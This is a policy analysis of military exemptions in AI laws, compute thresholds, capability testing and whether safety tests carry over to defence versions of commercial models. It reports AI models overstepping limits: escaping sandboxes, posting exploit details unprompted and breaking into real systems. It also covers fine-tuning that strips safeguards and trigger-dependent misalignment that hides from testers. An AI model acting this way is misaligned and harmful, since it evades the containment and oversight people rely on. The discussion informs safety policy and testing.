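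The broader exemptions leave few duties in place, though Italy's law keeps more than the others. The excluded activities must still respect constitutional rights, and AI must not undermine democratic political life or expose public debate to unlawful interference. Article 6(2) also applies the law's principles on development, which require that the quality, reliability and security of the data and processes used be guaranteed and monitored in proportion to the sector.

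The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts both national security and national defence, but attaches conditions only to the national security exemption. National security activities must be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and must respect democratic institutions. The European Commission (2025), in its proposal for the EU to conclude the treaty, explains that the unconditional exemption for defence follows from the Council of Europe's founding Statute. Armies remain bound by other treaties. The duties that still apply under Italy's law and the convention don't require anyone to test a military model for dangerous capabilities.

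None of these texts pairs its exemption with a separate statute on defence AI, although Italy's law calls for regulations on how its principles apply to the intelligence services, the cybersecurity agency, and public and private bodies working exclusively for national security. It does not call for regulations on the armed forces. In the United States, presidential directives such as National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 address national security. The United Kingdom has no comprehensive AI act from which to exempt its forces. Its Ministry of Defence uses an internal policy, Joint Service Publication 936, which according to the law firm Taylor Wessing requires ethical assessments and a tiered process for managing risk. This is more than most exempt armies have to do under their countries' AI laws, but the ministry can rewrite the policy without a vote in Parliament.

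### The exemptions side by side

| Text | What is exempt | Purpose required | Who decides | What ends the exemption | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, national security | Activities | "Related to" national security | Each state | No express rule | International law, human rights, respect for democratic institutions |
| Council of Europe convention, defence | The whole subject | Matters of national defence | Set by the treaty | No express rule | Nothing under the convention |
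| South Korea | AI, including models | Developed and used solely for defence or national security | Government, by decree | Any other use | No duty stated |
| Italy | Activities of named bodies | Defence or specified national security work | Bodies named in the law | Another body or purpose | Constitutional rights, democratic safeguards, development principles |
| Vietnam | Activities | Solely defence, security or cipher | Not stated | No express rule in Article 1 | No duty stated |
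| Brazil (bill) | AI systems | Developed and used solely for defence | Not stated | Any other use | No duty stated |
| Canada (lapsed bill) | Anything a listed official directs or controls | None | Officials named in the bill; regulations could add more | End of that control | No duty stated |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI in national security systems | Set by the system's function or classification | Agency | Use outside such a system | Nothing under the memorandum |
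| California SB 53 | Harm from lawful federal activity | None, but the activity must be lawful | Developer first, then attorney general and courts | Not needed | Duties on the model and all other harm |
| UN panel and dialogue | Military topics | Military domain | General Assembly | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### The defence-tuned copy of Model A under three laws

Suppose Model A took more than 10^26 operations to train and its developer has revenue above $500 million. The developer delivers the copy fine-tuned on military data to a defence ministry. The cases below apply different laws to the same weights and the same customer plans.

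A copy of a public model fine-tuned for Vietnam's defence ministry is almost certainly exempt, because fine-tuning it for the ministry and running it on the ministry's network are both activities dedicated solely to defence. Training the original model was not, so the public version stays under the law. The copy's status would have been less clear under the October 2025 draft, which exempted *systems* developed, deployed and used exclusively for defence, because the ministry's system contains a model that the company first developed for the public. The exemption removes less protection for the public than it might elsewhere, since the final law bases its risk classes on a system's effects, sector and number of users, and omits the draft's definitions of general-purpose models and systemic risk.

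In South Korea, whether the copy is exempt depends on when its development began. If it began with fine-tuning, the copy is a new AI product made solely for defence, and the exemption applies as long as the decree covers it. If it began with pre-training, the copy fails the test, because most of its capabilities come from work done for the general public. The second reading fits the words "developed and used solely" better. It would also keep the copy subject to Article 32's safety measures if it meets the compute threshold. But the army could then get an exemption only for costly models built from scratch, and the defence ministry is unlikely to accept this for long. The government could probably settle the matter in the decree.

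California's SB 53 covers a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model even if the customer is the US defence department. The law adds the computing used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training run, so the copy is still a frontier model. Making it available to a third party for use counts as deployment. If the changes are substantial, the developer must publish a transparency report by the time of delivery, including the model's intended uses and a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. The developer describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial, which gives it some room to avoid a new report.

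The assessment can leave out the damage from an autonomous cyberattack that the armed forces lawfully launch, but it has to include the risk that criminals will steal the copy and use it to build a biological weapon, since theft isn't a lawful federal activity. It's less clear whether the federal exclusion covers loss of control. If the model slips out of its operators' control during a lawful mission and attacks a hospital network, the developer could argue that the risk came from the mission. The attorney general could answer that the government never chose to attack the hospital. Under the incident rules, a developer has to report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The federal exclusion doesn't affect that duty, because the definition doesn't depend on the term "catastrophic risk".

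The developer may redact whatever national security requires from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. A contract that forbade any public mention of the copy would probably override the duty to publish, but not necessarily the duty to assess the risk, because a company can do that without telling anyone. If the buyer were the British Ministry of Defence, neither the federal exclusion nor the contract clause would apply. California's legislators seem to have been more concerned with avoiding a conflict with the federal government than with exempting defence itself.

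That conflict may come anyway. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and kill switches, and that a US Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws. In November, the Governor of California's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53 mostly requires developers to write, publish and report, and much of that is compatible with federal contracts. An order to shut down a model that the armed forces were using would be harder to reconcile with those contracts, and whether California could enforce it would depend on the meaning of "strictly conflicts".

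## Capability as the trigger, and why it exists before a purpose is chosen

SB 53 covers the defence-tuned copy of Model A because California's legislators set the law's scope by the amount of computing that went into a model, which doesn't change with the customer. Counting computing operations is the easiest way for officials to detect capability, but they can also test what a model does or designate particular models as covered. They can do any of this before the model has a buyer, which matters because a model may be able to do dangerous things months before anyone decides what it is for.

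### Counting operations

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with decimals), unless the developer persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and does not let the developer argue for an exception.

A developer can estimate the total before training starts. For an ordinary language model, engineers use this approximation:

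training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the rough number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, somewhat smaller than the Model A of the Californian example:

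6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

This is more than twice the EU threshold and about a quarter of California's. The developer would have to meet the stricter EU duties, but the model wouldn't count as a frontier model in California. To bring the same network over California's threshold by pre-training alone, the developer would need to train it on about 83 trillion tokens.

The approximation leaves out post-training, which both laws count toward the total. It also has to be adjusted for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion of them on each token takes about as much compute to train as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU threshold even though the model is five times the size of the one above.

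Some very capable models now fall below the training-compute threshold in California's SB 53. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported this. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN adds that the figure includes post-training and that many of the models used considerably less. Another commenter points out that the wording leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. If so, SB 53 covers those few but not most of the others, including some that advanced the state of the art when they came out.

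A fixed computing threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to get more from the same computing. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature acts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies the Californian rules should cover as one of the important choices for the law's early years.

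Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed a different measure. Pachocki suggested that companies set common limits by pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training, and agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks ability more closely than compute does because it reflects better methods as well as bigger budgets. Kaplan considers it a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One drawback is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in post-training.

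### Compute as a measure of weapon risk

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that compute is a poor guide to weapon risk, whatever threshold a government picks. It mainly addresses US policy, including the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110 and the export controls on advanced chips. Officials justified these rules by citing biological weapons and cyberattacks, but based them on compute because it is easy to count. Nobody settled what "weaponization" meant, so when the Commerce Department dropped a chip export framework in 2025, within four months of issuing it, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy and didn't have to show that the danger had changed.

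They also complain that dangerous military AI can be tiny. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters, running on small computers about 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. By the approximation above, even a language model with 100 million parameters and a trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10^20 operations to train, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold.

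Gupta and Reddie would count a system as weaponized if someone deliberately uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. The second criterion is effectively a capability rule. Under it, a model that can design new pathogens would qualify whatever its developer intended, while a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can spot military targets would not.

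The drone examples seem more damaging to export controls than to safety duties on general-purpose models. A network that recognises tanks is dangerous because someone mounts it on a munition, and testing it for knowledge of pathogens would reveal little. It is also too specialised to fall under the EU's chapter on general-purpose models. A government can also set different compute thresholds for different subjects, as Executive Order 14110 did with a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Gupta and Reddie would keep compute thresholds but have officials revise them whenever tests show that a dangerous task takes less compute than was assumed when the threshold was set.

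### Direct tests and official designation

Gupta and Reddie propose testing a model's capabilities, which is harder than testing its knowledge. The existing Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark mostly tests for hazardous knowledge. A model could answer its questions about chemical precursors correctly and still be unable to work out a usable synthesis route. Gupta and Reddie would have the model produce the route, then score it on predicted toxicity, novelty and feasibility. For cyberattacks, testers would time the model as well as count its successes.

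Government testers already do something like this for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured models' cyber abilities since 2023. In 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. In April 2026, the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose model from Anthropic. When told to attack and given network access, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable systems.

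Tests have practical weaknesses as a legal trigger. Somebody has to decide which models are worth testing, and a benchmark can become too easy to tell strong models apart. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a long document of test results, Anthropic reports that the model solved all 35 challenges from a standard hacking benchmark in every one of ten trials. A result also applies only to the version tested. According to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to partners in April was much better. A regulator who tested only the early version would have underestimated the later one.

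Compute is therefore more useful for choosing which models to examine than for determining which are dangerous. The EU and California both use it to select models, then require developers to assess them. Neither requires a model to fail a test before the rules apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. This is a sensible backstop for small but capable models. It suits the ministry's Model B less well, because a model with one customer scores low on number of users and the Commission would need to know the model exists. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 also relies on officials to identify covered frontier models, and the National Security Agency has a classified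 benchmark.

### What the EU duties require

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it
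- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from developing or using the model
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft

A company could do all of this without knowing who its customers will be, except for part of the risk assessment, because the likely harm depends on who gets access and under what conditions.

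The EU duties as a whole still depend on a model going on the market, which is later than one might expect of a capability rule. However, the notification can fall due during training, and the preamble to the Act calls for evaluation before the market launch. SB 53 starts earlier. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, and a large developer has to assess catastrophic risks from its own internal use of the model. It also has to send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

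### The timing argument

The case for a capability trigger leans heavily on the order in which things happen. It runs roughly as follows:

1. General training produces abilities that nobody ordered.
2. Before release, thieves can steal or copy the weights, and the developer can use the model internally.
3. Customers attach purposes to the model later, and change them.
4. Duties that depend on purpose therefore start too late.

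The premises differ in how well they are supported and in how well they apply to different military models, though none is outlandish. Mythos Preview is a good case to test them on because Anthropic published so much about it.

#### Where the hacking ability came from

Anthropic says it trained Mythos Preview on public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then did substantial post-training to make it a well-behaved assistant. Nothing in that description is specific to hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a programme to let selected organisations use the model for defence, attributes the model's cyber abilities to strong coding and reasoning. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company did not explicitly train for these abilities, which followed from general improvements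 in coding, reasoning and working independently.

A programmer who debugs software has to work out what the code does with input its author never expected, and an attacker does much the same thing. But an attack takes two steps that call for different skills. The attacker first finds a weakness, such as a place where the program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The attacker then turns it into an exploit by finding input that corrupts the memory precisely enough to make the computer run the attacker's own code.

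In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic was most concerned by the second skill, the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and join these into a complete chain. One of Anthropic's tests used 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, without the browser's usual outer defences. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. Mythos Preview could use four distinct bugs to run its own code, whereas Opus 4.6 could use one, and not reliably.

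To measure the jump, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is ahead of the trend.

Epoch AI was less sure of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. Anthropic says the model found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Reports of high-severity and critical flaws from 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in usage credits for the effort, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with that much funding. On curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already scanned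 with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found a single low-severity flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

Outsiders have confirmed that the ability exists, or at least the more worrying half of it, but not that it was unintended. That claim is Anthropic's own, and checking it would require access to the training data and the tasks used in post-training. An unintended ability can still be foreseeable. Anthropic had early signs during training that the model would be very strong, and for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. It seems that a testing duty could detect surprises of this size.

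#### Before release

Anthropic's staff had an early version of the model from 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. In one test, a researcher's simulated user told it to escape from a secured computer and send a message. It did so using an exploit that gave it broad internet access. Then, without being told to, it posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites. At that point the model had no ordinary outside customers, only the developer, its testers and some pilot users.

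More serious harm followed in July 2026, during an evaluation of OpenAI agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had deployed these agents for a customer, so a duty that began at sale or first use would not yet have applied.

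The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it eventually found four cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in released versions, as is standard in such tests. The earliest case, in January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

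These incidents are strong evidence that a model can pose risks before release, but they also complicate the case for capability rules, because in each one the harm happened during the kind of test such a rule requires. With the safeguards off, only the test environment separates a capable model from the outside world. A duty to test could therefore increase the risk unless it comes with a duty to contain the test.

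The incidents are also not evidence about theft, which is a separate part of the premise. That part rests on the fact that weights are files and a copy works as well as the original, so the danger from theft begins as soon as the weights are worth stealing. Protecting them only from the date of the first sale would leave them exposed for weeks or months. Independent monitors inside AI labs could watch this period. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's new proposals include such monitors.

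#### Purposes that arrive later

Mythos Preview served several purposes within a few months. Anthropic's staff first used it in their own work. In April the company gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. By June, according to an official cited by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during a government test. In October, Anthropic opened an expanded programme through which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

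An official classifying Mythos Preview by purpose would have reached a different answer each month in March, April and June. A test of what the model could do with a flawed browser engine would have been useful throughout that period.

However, the timing argument is strongest against duties that begin only once a purpose is chosen, such as the EU's requirements for high-risk systems. A defence exemption instead removes a duty that already applies. It can exempt a later version of Model A just as the army gives that version new data and tools, so the problem is duties ending early more than duties starting late.

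The argument is even weaker for Model B. It assumes that a model's purpose is chosen after training, but the ministry ordered Model B for a purpose that existed before the first training run. The case for covering Model B has to rest on capabilities the ministry didn't order and risks it can't fully control. A model trained for intelligence analysis may turn out to be good at writing exploits, and a thief could copy its weights before the ministry takes delivery.

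Testing for dangerous abilities, containing those tests and protecting the weights all have to start before a model's purpose is chosen, because the harm they are meant to prevent can happen before then. A rule that an officer must approve each target can wait until there is a targeting system. Supporters therefore cannot use the timing argument to justify applying every civilian duty to military AI.

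### Skills that developers choose, tools that armies add

Developers do train for particular skills. Kaplan lists solving science problems and writing code among the things that models learn through reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good results. A company that rewards a model for completing software tasks is choosing to build a strong programmer, and it should expect that model to be good at breaking software too. This weakens the premise that general training produces abilities that developers didn't choose. But the problem with a purpose-based rule remains, because such a rule depends on the model's intended use. An official who knows only that a model is meant to be a coding assistant, an ordinary civilian use, can't tell whether it can write exploits.

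Abilities that arrive after the developer has finished are a harder problem. An army may fine-tune the model on military data, connect it to classified databases or link it to sensors and weapons. The purpose then comes before the abilities, which don't come from general training. Spending more on running the model can have a similar effect. Anthropic reports that in outside testing, Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit on how much text the testers let it process, so the results were a lower bound. Epoch AI has doubts about the surge in discovered flaws for a related reason, which is that it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the effect of the spending. An armed force with a large budget and better tools could get more out of the same weights than the developer's tests measured.

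This again counts against the claim that the important abilities come from general training, and against the assumption that an early duty would be enough. An assessment before release can show that a model is already dangerous, but not that a ministry's version will be safe. A capability rule can deal with some of this by requiring a new assessment after a substantial change, as SB 53 does. But this requires access to the model when it becomes military, which is when governments are least willing to give it.

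The remaining objection is that ability isn't the same as risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends largely on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The target's defences matter too. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The software companies in Project Glasswing used the same ability to repair their products.

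This objection is to the conclusion, not the premises about training and purposes, because a model can have a dangerous ability without needing every possible restriction. That is a fair point about what the duties should contain, but it is a less persuasive reason to have none, since someone has to find out what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs. Safeguards also do little during a test or after a theft, the situations the timing argument is about.

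Military deployment could reduce some risks. A classified network with a few hundred vetted users probably makes it less likely that an amateur will get help with a weapon, and a ministry could reasonably ask for lighter duties for that reason. Such a network is less reassuring when the model can break out of an isolated network by itself, as OpenAI's models did in July.

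## Defence versions of commercial models and whether safety tests carry over

Reassessing a model after every substantial change takes time and money, so it matters how much of the original assessment still applies to a military version. That depends on what the supplier changed. Since 2025 the US armed forces have bought several customised versions of commercial models, and press releases and lawsuits have revealed some of the changes.

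### What the Pentagon has bought

Anthropic introduced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, exclusively for US national security agencies. According to Anthropic, they "refuse less" when handling classified material, understand intelligence documents better and are more proficient in languages the agencies need. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the US government, describes the version for classified networks as custom fine-tuned. It adds that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about military operations or threat analysis that Anthropic's rules for civilian customers would prohibit. Claude Gov is therefore closer to the fine-tuned copy of Model A than to the plain classified copy.

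In January 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) announced a version of ChatGPT for US government agencies. By June, OpenAI (2025) was also offering custom models for national security "on a limited basis". Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025) reported that in July the Pentagon chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI agents for national security missions, under contracts worth up to $200 million each.

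The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents from those contracts, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to build prototypes and exchange information with the Pentagon. They could receive test datasets for defence tasks and briefings on missions and threats. In return, they would report on their models' performance and forecast the risks of future models. The Pentagon hoped this would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. If that happened, the defence versions will have kept changing, and a test from the first month may have covered a model that is no longer in use.

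Most military staff get access through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini. It serves about 3 million people and handles sensitive but unclassified work. ChatGPT Mil was added in August 2026. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that xAI's Grok for Government arrived the same month, although the trade press had listed Grok as available months earlier.

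It is unclear how far ChatGPT Mil differs from the public ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised a custom version with safeguards in both the model and the platform. Two days later, Albergotti's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, while Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described all three chatbots as modified versions of the public ones. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quoted a defence official as saying that engineers had designed ChatGPT Mil "to be separate from the commercial model". These accounts could all be true if OpenAI kept the public model's weights and built a new system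 around them, with its own network, user accounts and data storage. That seems the most likely explanation, but none of the accounts confirms it.

OpenAI then signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, and Google reached one in April. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the deal, described the commitment as one to "modify safety filters" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. Filters are usually part of the system around the model, so Google could meet this commitment without changing Gemini's weights.

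On 1 May the War Department, as the US defence department now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several are better known for chips or cloud computing than for models, so the list does not show how many defence variants exist. Anthropic is missing because of its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use. In September, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company had lost in the appeals court.

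### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One of the contract papers lists what OpenAI would deliver under an expanded version of its 2025 deal, including testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The paper defines these as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) made the clause public. The outlet also obtained a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to the expanded version that day.

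OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the language, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it before signing. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government's handling of the paper makes the denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the paper was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The lawyer eventually said that the paper was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked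 out all the text under it.

The clause is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, since OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language, but it is much weaker evidence that the Pentagon got one. Heidy Khlaaf, *Mind the Gap*'s lead author and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". She may be right, but the clause does not define which requests the model should stop refusing. A model could answer nearly everything an intelligence analyst normally asks and still decline to design a nerve agent. The supplier could also train the model to refuse less but keep strict filters around it.

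OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the company signed, describes its safeguards more fully. The company said it would supply no models without safety training and would run the models only in the cloud, never on devices such as drones. It also said it would keep full control over its "safety stack", the filters and other protections around the model, and would have security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI also accused other AI companies of reducing their guardrails for national security customers. It has a commercial interest in both the claims about its own safeguards and the accusation, though Albergotti's reporting on Google and xAI gives the accusation some support.

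### Capability results and safeguard results

Suppose testers switch off the public Model A's refusals and filters, give it hacking tools and find that it can break into a well-defended network. The classified copy can do the same, because it has the same weights. The finding still applies if the classified copy refuses less or has a looser filter, since the testers had already removed both.

Earlier successes carry over to an unchanged model much better than earlier failures do, because the ministry may have better tools and a larger budget than the testers had.

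Safeguard tests depend on a combination of parts that a defence supplier may well take apart. As an illustration, say that Model A refuses 90% of dangerous requests and that a filter stops 90% of the harmful answers that remain. If the two fail independently, the share of dangerous requests that succeed is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

Without the filter, the classified copy would answer 10% of the requests. If fine-tuning then reduced refusals from 90% to 50%, it would answer 50%. A developer that published only the original 1% would have told the ministry almost nothing about either military version. Separate figures for the refusals and the filter would have been far more useful.

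The ministry may also need to score the answers differently. The Intercept found that the public ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. That refusal would pass a civilian safety test, but an air force planning a lawful operation might count it as a fault. Before anyone can test the military version's refusals, somebody has to decide which requests it should refuse.

The table applies this reasoning to the parts of a model and system that a supplier might change.

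| Part | Possible change for defence | Earlier capability results | Earlier safeguard and behaviour results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An exact copy, or one compressed to fit the customer's hardware | Hold for an exact copy; need a spot check after compression | Refusal results hold for an exact copy with the same system prompt; need a rerun after compression |
| Fine-tuning data | Military documents, rare languages, cyber data | Successes probably hold; failures lapse, above all in the subjects covered | Lapse, even if the data looks harmless |
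| Refusals | Fewer on classified or military subjects | Hold if the testers had removed refusals | Lapse |
| Filters | Looser, rebuilt or missing | Hold if the testers had switched them off | Results for the whole system lapse; results for the weights alone hold |
| System prompt | New instructions about users and permitted tasks | Successes hold if testers can still use the old prompt; failures are less certain | Need a rerun with the new prompt |
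| Tools | Classified databases, military software, sensors | Successes hold with the old tools; failures lapse | Lapse for anything the new tools let the model do |
| Network | An isolated or classified network | Hold for the same tools and computing budget | Results on containment and theft lapse |
| Monitoring | The customer watches, or nobody does | Hold | Results on detecting misuse lapse |

### Tools, networks and monitoring

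Connecting a model to tools can give it access to dangerous knowledge that its developer kept out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering remained largely effective through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But the models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool had retrieved it. A ministry that connects a similar model to a classified weapons library would therefore supply what the developer left out, without changing the model's weights.

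A classified network's isolation protects against some attacks, but the network is a new environment with its own weak points. A former defence official described to Nextgov how the Pentagon prepares a model for GenAI.mil. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds the environment. The National Security Agency then looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Earlier test results on these risks no longer apply when a model moves, and people who know the new network are repeating the tests. The official did not describe any new test of the information the model can provide on subjects such as pathogens, which is less necessary if the weights are unchanged.

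Monitoring varies a lot between suppliers. OpenAI says it can run and update its own classifiers, small models that flag forbidden uses, on the classified deployment. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it can neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A public test showing that Anthropic quickly detects and bans hackers would therefore not apply to such a deployment. More of OpenAI's earlier test results could carry over, but its classifiers would probably need adjusting, because a military cyber analyst's routine work may resemble a criminal's. The government withheld the entire "System Oversight" section of the 27 February contract paper, so outsiders can't check how the arrangement works.

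Some military uses have no earlier test results to carry over. In its complaint, Anthropic says it has never trained or tested Claude, including Claude Gov, for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. Good scores on coding or on refusing dangerous requests would be a poor substitute for such testing, since they don't measure whether the model can tell soldiers from civilians.

### What fine-tuning does to safety behaviour

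The clearest experiments on fine-tuning used weaker models than armed forces now buy, so the exact rates may not apply today. The experiments still show that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, then gave it 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Before the fine-tuning, about 2% of answers received the most harmful grade. Training on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, raised this to almost 90%. Harmless data also raised the rate, which went from under 6% to about 32% after training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

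The Alpaca result is the more relevant one for a defence ministry, which would presumably want to improve the model's language skills or document analysis without breaking its other refusals. The fine-tuning might break those refusals anyway. A developer that fine-tunes its own model can mix in plenty of safety data and fix the problems it notices. A professionally made defence version should therefore do better than the models in these experiments, but only a new test can show whether it does.

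Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

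A military cyber unit's training data would be full of security flaws, but whether such data causes broader misbehaviour seems to depend on what it implies about the model's motives. The misbehaviour did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Data that openly presents an exploit as part of an authorised operation may therefore be fairly safe to train on. However, in another experiment, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Its misaligned answers to other questions then also depended on the trigger, so testers who didn't know about it would have passed the model.

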